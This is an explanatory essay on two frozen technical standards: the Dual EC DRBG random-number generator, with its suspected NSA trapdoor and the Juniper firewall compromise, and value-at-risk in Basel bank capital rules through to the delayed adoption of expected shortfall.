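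The search is easy because the standard dropped so few bits. Each additional hidden byte multiplies the attacker's work by 256. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) puts the practical minimum at about 26 visible bytes, which leaves 2^48 possibilities. If the standard had dropped half of the 256 bits, the attacker would have had to try 2^128 possibilities, but the generator would have needed nearly twice as many steps to produce the same amount of output.

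An outsider who knows only P and Q can't use the trapdoor, because finding d would mean breaking elliptic curve encryption in general. But someone who chooses Q can pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP and easily calculate d from e, as with 4 and 3 in the toy example. A designer can rule this out by deriving Q from a public phrase with a published procedure. The Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, objected that the standard gave Q as a constant without stating where it came from.

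### Nine years on the approved list

The NSA first took Dual EC to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Kostyuk and Landau argue that this kept academic cryptographers away, because ANSI membership is too expensive for most universities and only national standards bodies can join ISO. When NIST later considered the generator, it relied on work that the public had barely seen.

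Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, described the trapdoor in a patent application with a priority date of January 2005. They suggested it could serve as a spare key for wiretaps and explained how to close it. A NIST researcher asked how the NSA had generated the points and learned that the agency didn't want anyone to discuss it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Priority date of Certicom's patent application |
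| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen sends NIST a paper showing that the output is slightly biased |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes the standard, Special Publication 800-90 |
| August 2007 | Shumow and Ferguson present the trapdoor at a cryptography conference |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on leaked NSA documents, and NIST advises against using Dual EC |
| April 2014 | NIST publishes a draft revision without it |
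| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final revision |

Before approving the generator, NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted it and found none. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST didn't ask whether someone could have corrupted it. In response to the concerns, the NSA noted that users could choose their own elliptic-curve points.

Dual EC had little to recommend it even without the trapdoor. *Dual EC*, by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, notes that it was much slower than the alternatives and that its output was more biased. Its supporters argued that its security rested on a hard mathematical problem, but this held only against attackers who didn't know d. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use it "under any circumstances" and said that replacing one generator with another is easy. But none of the three standards bodies withdrew it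 in response to the objections of 2006 and 2007, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, Project Bullrun's website of research on the generator.

### What the mandate contributed

No general rule required anyone to use Dual EC. Under FIPS 140, federal agencies had to buy validated modules, and the 2006 standard gave vendors a choice of four generators, of which Dual EC was the slowest. In September 2013, Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* counted 401 validated implementations of generators from the standard. Of these, 66 included Dual EC, and six of those offered no other generator.

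The mandate still helped Dual EC. The NSA used it to argue for approval, telling NIST that some NSA devices already used the generator and needed FIPS validation. Approval also made the generator look respectable. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that a company would be suspicious if the NSA asked it to use an obscure method, but would find it hard to refuse a request to use an official standard.

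Validation probably also discouraged vendors from replacing the NSA's points. In a 2015 letter, Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote that accreditation had required those points but that only certain Defense Department applications had to use them. Green replied that validation still involved testing against the NSA's points, so it wasn't clear how a vendor could get a certificate for a product with different ones. NIST's standard allowed other points, an option the NSA had offered in answer to NIST's concerns, but vendors had to buy a separate ANSI document to learn how to generate them.

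The most important commercial user was RSA Security, which made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a software library that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do this. Green describes RSA's response as an unclear partial denial. BSAFE had used Dual EC by default since 2004, two years before NIST published the standard, so NIST's approval can't explain RSA's original decision, though it probably helped to keep Dual EC as the default. RSA didn't warn developers against the default until 19 September 2013, days after NIST had advised against the generator and six years after Shumow and Ferguson's presentation. Green recorded the warning in an update to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

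An implementation of Dual EC could pass validation without anyone using it. OpenSSL had added the generator to its validated module because a sponsor asked for it. The module passed validation, but in December 2013 OpenSSL disclosed that a bug stopped the generator from working at all outside the tests. Apparently no customer had ever tried to use it. The developers decided not to fix the bug because changing validated code would have meant getting official approval again. Some of the 66 implementations on NIST's list may therefore never have been used.

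### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or between an employee and the office. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS that could let someone decrypt VPN connections.

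Checkoway and colleagues compared dozens of versions of ScreenOS to find out what had happened. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own point Q in place of the NSA's. As a further safeguard, ScreenOS was supposed to use Dual EC only to supply keys and starting values for a second generator, X9.31, the one later exploited in the DUHK attack. With this design, an eavesdropper would see only the output of X9.31 and could not use the trapdoor.

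A programming error defeated the safeguard. ScreenOS put 32 bytes of Dual EC output into a temporary store, and X9.31 was then supposed to overwrite them eight bytes at a time, using a counter. But the program had already used the same counter when copying the Dual EC output and left it at 32. The X9.31 loop therefore never ran, and ScreenOS sent the raw Dual EC output over the network.

In the same release, Juniper lengthened the nonces in its VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32. With 20 bytes, an attacker would have had to try 2^96 possibilities to find the generator's state. The longer nonces contained 30 bytes from one point, which an attacker could use to find the state, and two from the next, which were enough to check the answer. The attacker could then predict the secret number that the device would use to agree on a key, and decrypt the connection.

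As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all of these changes. Until 2012, only someone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have exploited them, and it isn't clear that anyone did. Then an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the altered version still passed. Juniper distributed it to customers for more than three years.

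To test the attack, the researchers bought a Juniper device and installed a Q for which they knew d. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each using only its own traffic. For one of the three, an attacker would also need to guess a shared password, so a strong password would have kept the traffic safe.

An accredited laboratory tested ScreenOS for FIPS 140 with X9.31 as its generator and failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. Statistical tests couldn't have revealed the intruder's change either, because the output looks equally random with either Q. Juniper's staff seem to have misunderstood their own product. In October 2013, the company assured customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31, but by then neither was true. Juniper's first fix, in 2015, was to restore its original Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press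 covered the researchers' findings.

Kostyuk and Landau cite a 2021 Bloomberg report that Juniper had adopted Dual EC at the request of the Defense Department and that hackers linked to the Chinese government had replaced the point Q. If the report is right, a foreign government took over a weakness that a US agency had promoted. Juniper has never explained publicly why it chose Dual EC or how it generated its original Q.

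### What is proven and what is inferred

Anyone can check the mathematics of the trapdoor, and researchers have shown that it works on a real device. Someone certainly replaced Juniper's Q, since the company published the corrected software. The intruder very likely knew the matching d, because the change would otherwise have served no purpose. There is no public record of any messages the intruder decrypted, and Juniper warned customers that they couldn't detect whether anyone had used the flaw against them.

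The designers' intent has to be inferred. Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse the NSA of building the trapdoor deliberately. The strongest evidence of intent came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. One memo described getting a standard approved as "a challenge in finesse".

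Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In March 2007, NIST published a small change to Dual EC. In the original version, mixing extra data into the generator before each output made the trapdoor hard to use, even if an attacker could guess the data. Project Bullrun found that the change removed this obstacle. An NSA employee also co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, which would have made computers send longer nonces when they opened secure web connections. Longer nonces are harmless with a good generator, but with Dual EC they give eavesdroppers more output to work with. The proposal never became a standard, but researchers found it in BSAFE, and it later turned up in Canon printers.

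Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, as Green concedes, but it is hard to find one that covers them all. Wertheimer called the NSA's failure to drop Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable" and blamed the cost to the Defense Department of switching algorithms. He didn't explain how the agency had chosen Q. Kostyuk and Landau treat the NSA's responsibility as established. It is by far the most likely explanation, although nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number for the standard's Q.

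### Subversion and delay

If the NSA did choose Q to create a trapdoor, it subverted the standard. DES became unsafe as computers got faster, but Dual EC was no safer when NIST approved it than when NIST removed it. A fixed review date would have helped only if the reviewers had asked who chose the points and how.

As with methods that merely became outdated, published criticism wasn't enough to remove Dual EC. NIST advised against using it six years and one month after Shumow and Ferguson's presentation, and removed it seven years and ten months after the presentation. NIST took about as long to advise against periodic password changes, but password expiry affected millions of users and a great many systems, whereas the document that specified Dual EC already gave vendors three better generators.

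Dual EC was slower and more biased than the alternatives, so NIST could not reasonably have defended it in 2007 by arguing that the trapdoor was only a possibility. By the standard used for password expiry, its approval was frozen well before 2013, even though no rule forced most vendors to choose it. NIST acted within days of the 2013 newspaper reports, which added evidence of intent, but the mathematical case against the generator had not changed since 2007.

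### How NIST regained cryptographers' trust

NIST depended on outside cryptographers to find flaws in proposed standards. Kostyuk and Landau trace part of the failure to NIST's lack of staff. The agency had only four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC, and US law required it to consult the NSA. In 2014 it reviewed what had gone wrong and asked a panel of outside experts to do the same. One panel member, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, recommended that all of NIST's communication with the NSA about standards be written and public.

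By 2019, NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers. Under rules it published in 2016, it accepts contributions to proposed standards only in writing and names the NSA as a designer of any standard the NSA helps write. These rules address subversion more directly than further product testing would, because they let outsiders see who proposed each part of a method. NIST still consults the NSA and may withhold the names of the individuals involved.

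NIST's next big test was the search for encryption that could resist quantum computers. Leading cryptographers attended its 2015 workshop, and it later received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Kostyuk and Landau attribute this recovery to the open and widely admired competition NIST had run to choose AES, its quick response to the scandal, and the lack of any other organisation with the staff and standing to replace it.

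People can take part in NIST's work without fully trusting the agency. An unnamed cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that an algorithm chosen by NIST ends up in use all over the world, which gives even someone who doubts the agency a good reason to take part. Two of their more favourable sources also had ties to NIST. Bart Preneel had served on the 2014 panel, and Steve Lipner chaired a federal board that advises the agency. Landau herself had once served on that board.

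Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who investigated Dual EC, remained unconvinced. He complained that NIST was issuing standards too quickly for outsiders to check them properly, and he doubted that it had ended all private communication with the NSA. Kostyuk and Landau consider him largely an outlier, but written rules alone can't prove that such communication ended.

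## What value-at-risk measures and what it leaves out

Value-at-risk (VaR) had several well-known weaknesses when the Basel Committee adopted it in 1996. Unlike Dual EC's designers, who never acknowledged its main weakness, the Committee listed these and added a safety margin to cover them. Critics thought the margin didn't solve the problem, and some argued that requiring every bank to use VaR would make markets more dangerous.

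### A number from a list of losses

VaR is the smallest number x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ c, where L is the portfolio's loss over the chosen period and c is the chosen confidence level.

Suppose a trading desk has these results over 20 days, in thousands of dollars, with losses as positive numbers and gains as negative ones:

−12, 5, −3, 8, −20, 14, 2, −7, 31, −1, 6, −15, 9, 3, −4, 22, −9, 11, −2, 47

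The desk lost $22,000 or less on 18 of the 20 days, or 90% of them. Any lower threshold would cover at most 17 days, so the 90% VaR is $22,000. It would still be $22,000 if the worst loss had been $47 million instead of $47,000, because VaR depends on how often losses exceed a threshold and not on how large those losses are.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. At the same 90% level, those are the worst two days, with losses of $31,000 and $47,000, so expected shortfall is $39,000. If the larger loss were $47 million instead, expected shortfall would rise to about $23.5 million.

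In historical simulation, a bank takes its current holdings and calculates what they would have gained or lost under each past movement in prices. It doesn't use its actual past losses because its holdings change. Another common method is to estimate how much prices vary and how closely they move together. If the gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations.

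### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

The Committee's 1988 capital accord dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers wouldn't repay. In April 1993 the Committee proposed an additional capital requirement for market risk, which every bank would calculate with a standardised method. Banks objected that this method gave them too little credit for diversification and ignored the most accurate techniques. They would also have to measure their risk twice, once for the regulator and once for themselves.

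The Basel Committee took these complaints seriously. In *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995), it worried that a crude required method could discourage banks from improving their own, a concern close to crowding out.

In late 1994 the Basel Committee asked 15 banks to calculate the VaR of an identical portfolio of about 350 positions. Their answers varied widely, partly because some of the portfolio data was ambiguous and the banks treated options differently. After the Committee allowed for these factors, slightly over half of the answers fell within a fairly close range. Banks also differed in how much past data they used, from a few months to several years, and in how they combined the risks of different markets.

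The Committee found the results "sufficiently reassuring" to let banks use their own models within limits. This was generous, since nearly half of the answers remained outside the range. The exercise also compared the banks only with one another, so it didn't test how well any of them had predicted the portfolio's later losses.

Supporters expected the new approach to make capital requirements more accurate. In *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, Hendricks and Hirtle (1997) argued that charges based on banks' own models should follow the banks' true risks more closely, and thought the models would help supervisors compare risks between banks and over time.

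### The 1996 capital formula

The final rule used a 99% VaR over ten trading days. A bank had to hold capital equal to the higher of two amounts:

capital = max(yesterday's VaR, k × average VaR over the previous 60 business days)

The multiplier k was at least 3. For most holdings, a bank could calculate its ten-day VaR by multiplying its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If its one-day VaR stayed at $10 million and k was 3, its ten-day VaR would be $31.6 million and its capital requirement about $95 million. The previous day's VaR would determine the requirement only if it exceeded k times the recent average.

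Many banks thought a multiplier of 3 was too high. The Basel Committee replied that extreme price movements were more common than a normal distribution implied, and that past patterns could change abruptly. Models also couldn't properly capture exceptional events, and they generally ignored trading within the day. These were good reasons for a margin, but the Committee gave no calculation to show why the multiplier should be 3. EU banks that use their own models were still applying a multiplier of at least 3 in 2026, according to the Bundesbank's *Market risk*.

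### The traffic-light backtest

To check the models, supervisors count exceptions, which are days when a bank loses more than its VaR. They use one-day VaR because a bank's holdings may change so much in ten days that the comparison would mean little. The test covers the latest 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in that period.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) divides the results into three zones:

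| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 |

The first increase is meant to correct for a model that covers 98% of outcomes instead of 99%, as five exceptions in 250 days suggest. In a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier should rise from 3 to about 3.4. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, but in the red zone the increase is almost always automatic.

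An accurate model can still fail through bad luck. If each day is independent, the probability of exactly n exceptions is:

P(n) = C(250, n) × 0.01^n × 0.99^(250−n)

C(250, n) is the number of ways to choose n days out of 250. The probabilities for zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions and about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red zone.

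Bad models can also pass. A model that covers only 98% of outcomes will produce, on average, twice as many exceptions as it should, but it has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone. A model that covers 97% has a 13% chance. If results are normally distributed, the 97% model's VaR would have to rise by nearly 25% to meet the 99% standard.

The Committee used three zones because, as it acknowledged, no single pass mark could reliably separate good models from bad ones. It preferred an imperfect test to leaving everything to supervisors' judgement. Unlike the encryption and payment card tests, the backtest let supervisors compare a model's predictions with real losses.

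But the calculation above assumes that an exception on one day doesn't make another more likely the next. In a crisis, exceptions tend to cluster, because a model based on calmer months underestimates risk for many days in a row. A loss slightly above VaR also counts the same in the zones as one ten times larger, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about large losses. And since the test uses one-day losses, it can't show whether multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten gives a good estimate of ten-day losses.

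### When diversification appears to add risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) made the best-known theoretical objection to VaR in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They set out four properties that a risk measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent". VaR lacks one of them, subadditivity, which requires the risk of two holdings together to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. A measure without this property can penalise a bank for diversifying.

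Suppose two independent bonds each have a 0.9% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each bond has a 99.1% chance of no loss, so its 99% VaR is 0. The chance that neither bond loses anything is 0.991², or about 98.2%, which is below 99%, so the pair's 99% VaR is 100.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. For one bond, that 1% consists of a 0.9% chance of losing 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing nothing, so the average loss is 90. For the pair, it consists of a 0.0081% chance of losing 200 and a 0.9919% chance of losing 100, so the average loss is (0.0081 × 200) + (0.9919 × 100), or about 100.8.

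| Holding | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.9% | 0 | 90 |
| Twice as much of the same bond | 0.9% | 0 | 180 |
| One of each bond | 1.8% | 100 | 100.8 |

VaR can favor putting all of a bank's money in one bond over spreading it across many similar bonds. If the bond's probability of default is below the VaR cutoff, such as 1% for a 99% VaR, the single-bond portfolio has a VaR of zero. Expected shortfall favors the diversified portfolio because it counts the size of losses beyond the cutoff. The capital rules' multiplier of three doesn't correct the problem, because the VaR it multiplies is zero.

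The 1996 rules limited this problem by adding a separate charge for risks specific to one issuer, such as default, because banks had shown little evidence that their models captured these risks. VaR is also subadditive if results follow a normal distribution or another elliptical distribution. The objection matters most for holdings that usually make small gains and occasionally suffer very large losses.

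### The warnings of 2001

In 2001 the Basel Committee asked for comments on its Basel II proposals, which would extend the use of banks' own models to other kinds of risk. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), sent on 31 May, strongly criticised the proposals. Most of its seven signatories worked at the London School of Economics.

Critics argued that VaR left out the information regulators needed most. Two assets could each have a VaR of $1 million even if the maximum loss was $1.1 million on one and $100 million on the other. A bank could legally game the measure by selling options that earned regular fees but caused enormous losses less than 1% of the time. This would reduce the bank's measured risk while increasing the damage from a rare disaster.

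The group also pointed out that multiplying by the square root of ten works only under very strong conditions, including normally distributed returns and constant volatility. They were less fair in complaining that regulators were requiring capital against an event that happens about 2.5 times a year. That is the frequency of a one-day 99% loss, but the market risk rule used a ten-day loss and at least tripled it.

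Their most original objection was that risk is endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on how people respond to it. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a risk forecast can change the market if many banks act on it. The process might work like this:

1. Prices fall, so banks lose capital while their models report higher risk.
2. To meet the capital rule, banks have to raise more capital or sell risky assets. Raising capital quickly is expensive, so many sell.
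3. The sales push prices down further.
4. Other banks with similar models then have to sell too.

Without the rule, institutions more willing to take risks might buy the assets and slow the fall, but the rule also limits how much they can buy. In simulations by Daníelsson and two co-authors, VaR rules lowered prices and liquidity and could cause a market to collapse when it otherwise would not have.

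The group gave two historical examples. In 1987 many investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fell, and their simultaneous selling deepened the stock market crash. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as traders abandoned the same bet on the dollar. These cases are good evidence that crowded strategies make crashes worse, but not that VaR rules do, because the first happened before such rules existed and the second involved hedge funds and ordinary companies as well as banks. As of 2001, the evidence against the rules came from simulations.

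If the argument is right, requiring a method can reduce its validity even if nobody games it. Danielsson (2002) made the related point in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that statistics from calm markets are a poor guide to a crisis, because people behave differently in one. One of the 2001 signatories, Charles Goodhart, had warned in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials rely on them for control.

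The group wanted the Committee to encourage better risk measures, including coherent ones, and ended its introduction with "Reconsider before it is too late." The Committee had this detailed warning six years before the financial crisis began.

### Why expected shortfall was harder to test

VaR also had serious defenders. It gives managers and supervisors one easily understood number, and counting exceptions is simple. Daníelsson himself later co-wrote a paper whose 2005 version was subtitled "The case for Value-at-Risk". He and his co-authors explained that banks and regulators preferred VaR to expected shortfall mainly because VaR needed less data and was easier to backtest.

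In 250 days, the worst 1% of results consists of two or three losses, which is little data for an estimate. VaR estimates where those losses begin, while expected shortfall estimates their average size, which a single extreme day can greatly change.

A more theoretical defence of VaR is that it is elicitable, meaning that there is a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting its true value. Suppose a forecaster pays 99 cents for every dollar by which a day's loss exceeds the forecast, and 1 cent for every dollar by which it falls below. Raising the forecast by a dollar saves 99 cents on days with larger losses and adds 1 cent on the others. These amounts balance on average when 1% of losses exceed the forecast, so forecasting the 99% VaR minimises the expected payment. A supervisor can score two models this way on the same days and see which did better.

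In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such rule exists for expected shortfall. A small example shows why, using the average of the worst half of outcomes to keep the arithmetic simple:

1. Portfolio A always loses 10, so its expected shortfall is 10.
2. Portfolio B has a 25% chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected shortfall is also 10, because the worst half of its outcomes is an equal mix of 20 and 0.
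3. Now let a fair coin decide which portfolio the bank holds. The chances of losing 20, 10 and 0 become 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%. The worst half contains all of the 20s and some of the 10s, and its average is 12.5.
4. A scoring rule that made 10 the best forecast for A and for B would also make 10 the best forecast for the coin flip, because the expected score is just the average of the other two. But the right answer is 12.5, so the rule would reward a wrong forecast.

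*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concluded that, because expected shortfall isn't elicitable, supervisors could not backtest it by comparing models' scores. It also noted that elicitability matters for comparing several models, not for checking one. This greatly weakens the objection, because the 1996 backtest only checks whether a bank's own model is accurate. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, in *What Is the Best Risk Measure in Practice?* (2013), pointed out that variance, a standard measure of spread, isn't elicitable either.

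To get around the problem, they also proposed that a supervisor first test the VaR forecast, then treat it as a fixed threshold. Expected shortfall is then roughly the average of losses beyond the threshold, and averages are elicitable. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) developed another approach, testing VaR at several levels at once. Because expected shortfall is an average of the VaRs further into the tail, a model that passes at several of those levels probably estimates expected shortfall reasonably well.

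VaR and expected shortfall can be scored as a pair. *Expected Shortfall Is Jointly Elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) used such a scoring rule to compare models in 10,000 simulations of 250 trading days. In one version, the bank's model left out daily information that a better standard model used. Traditional backtests still tended to accept the bank's model because it had about the right number of exceptions overall, even though its VaR was too high on some days and too low on others.

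Fissler and colleagues suggested requiring banks to show that their own models beat a standard one, much as a drug company may have to show that a new drug works better than an existing treatment. This could give banks a reason to keep improving models that already pass the 1996 test.

These replies answer most of the theoretical objection to testing expected shortfall, but data about rare losses are still scarce. That scarcity was a better reason than elicitability to prefer VaR. It was also a reason to doubt VaR, because a bank with too few extreme losses to estimate their average size has little evidence about the dangers that VaR leaves out.

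## Why value-at-risk stayed in bank capital rules

The financial crisis that began in 2007 gave regulators the evidence on extreme losses that they had lacked when they adopted VaR. VaR models did badly, and in 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. At the end of 2026, large banks in the EU, the UK and the United States still used VaR to calculate their capital.

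### VaR in the crisis

UBS reported 29 exceptions (days with losses above VaR) in 2007, against the two or three expected from an accurate 99% model. Deutsche Bank reported 12 in 2007 and 35 in 2008. Ten or more exceptions put a bank in the red zone of the Basel backtest.

Some banks did better. Goldman Sachs reported ten exceptions in 2007, fewer than the 12 or 13 a year that its 95% VaR should produce.

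Before the crisis, some models had overstated risk. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang studied six large Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The traffic-light test couldn't catch this error because it penalises a bank only for too many exceptions. A bank could therefore spend years in the green zone without showing that its model would work in a crisis.

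UBS lost $18.7 billion in 2007 on investments linked to US home loans. According to its 2008 report to shareholders, it had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on many of these positions and treated them as fully hedged, so the positions added almost nothing to its value-at-risk (VaR). The bank's ten-day VaR was in the hundreds of millions of Swiss francs. With a multiplier of 3, a VaR of 500 million francs would have required 1.5 billion francs of capital, a small fraction of the loss.

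This comparison is a little unfair to VaR, because the losses built up over months and the rule covered ten days. But the rule assumed that a bank could sell or hedge its holdings within ten days, and in 2007 many mortgage investments had hardly any buyers.

The Turner Review, a March 2009 report by the chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, criticised VaR models' reliance on short periods of recent data. Markets had been calm, so measured risk was low just before the crisis, when the danger to the whole system was high. The review also warned that VaR could lead banks to sell at the same time, much as the London School of Economics group had argued in 2001. It recommended requiring several times as much capital for trading and reconsidering whether regulators should rely on VaR at all.

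The Basel Committee reached a similar conclusion in July 2009. It said that most losses since mid-2007 had occurred in banks' trading books, the holdings they keep for trading, and that the capital rules had missed some of the main risks. Many banks had lost much more than their minimum capital for market risk.

### Under-reporting and a convenient new model

Bad data alone could explain these failures, but banks also had a reason to report a low VaR, since it reduces the capital they need. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng looked for signs of underreporting by testing whether banks had more exceptions after their equity fell. They used quarterly reports from 18 large banks in North America and Europe for 2002 to 2012. Equity is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, so a bank short of it gains most from a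 lower capital requirement.

A fall in equity of one standard deviation was followed by about 1.3 additional exceptions in the next quarter, compared with a total of about 0.6 per quarter for an accurate model. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and in periods of stress across the financial system. The Basel multiplier jumps at five exceptions, which changes how much a bank gains by under-reporting. Results from a test using this jump were also consistent with a motive to save capital.

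This is fairly strong evidence because the researchers compared the same banks at different times and allowed for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter, but it can't show what anyone intended. A weak bank may also hold assets whose risks are unusually hard to model, although that doesn't easily explain why behaviour changed around the multiplier's threshold.

JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 show how a model change can remove a constraint on traders. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, had built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. In January the office exceeded its VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank introduced a new model, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report. The office was back within its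 limit without selling anything. It then expanded the portfolio, which grew from $51 billion in net face value at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

JPMorgan's investigation found that staff ran the model partly by copying numbers between spreadsheets. One formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the measured change and made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank went back to its old model in May and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

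The bank's investigators accepted that some staff had sincerely thought the old model overstated risk, but the people who wanted a lower number had pressed for the new model's quick approval. Even the corrected figure only estimated losses on one bad day, so it gave little idea of how much the bank could lose on a position that would take months to unwind.

### A second VaR, then expected shortfall

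The Committee's quick fix, known as Basel 2.5, added to VaR instead of replacing it. From the end of 2011, banks had to calculate a second, "stressed" VaR for their current holdings using price movements from a 12-month period of severe losses, such as 2008. The new capital formula for a bank's main market risks was:

capital = max(yesterday's VaR, k × average VaR) + max(yesterday's stressed VaR, s × average stressed VaR)

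The multipliers k and s were both at least 3. A bank with a steady ten-day VaR of $31.6 million would have needed about $95 million of capital under the 1996 rule. If its stressed VaR was twice as high, the second term would add about $190 million, for a total of $285 million. Other new charges covered defaults and falls in credit ratings. The Committee's 2009 impact study estimated that capital for market risk would rise by more than 200% on average, though the median increase was about 100%.

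Stressed VaR dealt with the problem of data from calm periods, but it still did not measure the size of losses beyond the 99% threshold. The Committee gave this as a main reason for proposing expected shortfall in May 2012.

The replacement is part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), a set of rules the Committee adopted in January 2016. It revised them in January 2019, after central-bank governors and senior supervisors had asked it to correct problems with the rules' calibration. A bank that uses its own models has to calculate expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of outcomes in a period of stress. It assumes that getting out of a position takes 10 to 120 days, depending on the market, instead of ten days for every position.

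The new standard keeps VaR as a check. Supervisors still count exceptions at the 99% level for the whole bank, and they also count them for each trading desk. A desk has to stop using its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. An accurate model would average about six a year at 97.5%. A model can pass both counts and still underestimate the largest losses.

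### Ten years of postponement

The Committee's members agreed to apply the final version by January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. Most of the largest financial centres missed the new date, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) recounts.

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | Applied the new rules by mid-2024 |
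| European Union | Moved the start from January 2025 to 2026, then to 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Planned to start the standardised approach in 2027 and internal models in 2028 |
| United States | Re-proposed the rules on 19 March 2026 without a start date |

Banks without approved models must use the standardised approach, a formula that regulators supply. The UK delayed its rules for internal models after the US and the EU had stalled, as Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028* reported. The US consultation was due to last 90 days, and the US agencies do not seem to have issued a final rule since. *FRTB*, Risk.net's news page on the subject, reports that the US proposal's new thresholds for trading activity would exempt eight US dealers.

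VaR-based capital meets the definition of a frozen method. Regulators had strong evidence against VaR by 2009, but the delay should probably be counted from January 2019, when they had a final alternative. A January 2027 start for the replacement in the EU comes eight years after that, much longer than an ordinary revision takes. The classification needs some qualification, because Basel 2.5 had already corrected part of the problem and regulators have found real flaws in the replacement.

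### The EU's multiplier

By 2025, the European Commission had used up its power to postpone the rules. In June 2026 it adopted a regulation that would let the new framework start on 1 January 2027 but cancel much of its effect for three years.

The main device is a multiplier for banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise. Each bank can choose whether to use it and recalculates it every three months. In effect:

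multiplier = capital under Basel 2.5 ÷ capital under the new rules

A bank that needs €100 million of capital under Basel 2.5 and €125 million under the new rules has a multiplier of 0.8, which brings its requirement back to €100 million. If its trading changes and the two figures become €110 million and €165 million, the next multiplier is about 0.67 and the requirement is €110 million. The estimate under the new rules has risen by €40 million, but the requirement has risen by only €10 million.

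Each quarterly recalculation of the multiplier resets the requirement to the level given by the old method. Between recalculations, the multiplier stays fixed and the requirement moves with the new method. Banks must also keep reporting their Basel 2.5 results, so a bank with approved VaR models will need to run them until the end of 2029 or until it gives up the multiplier. A bank that stops using the multiplier can't resume.

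The regulation also suspends the consequences of the profit and loss attribution test, which was supposed to stop banks from using crude models. The test compares a desk's daily gains or losses under the risk model with those under the more detailed models the bank uses to price its holdings. Under the original rules, a desk fails if the two differ too much, and it must then use the standardised approach. Until the end of 2029, desks that fail could keep their models, because the regulation requires banks to treat their two sets of results as if they were close.

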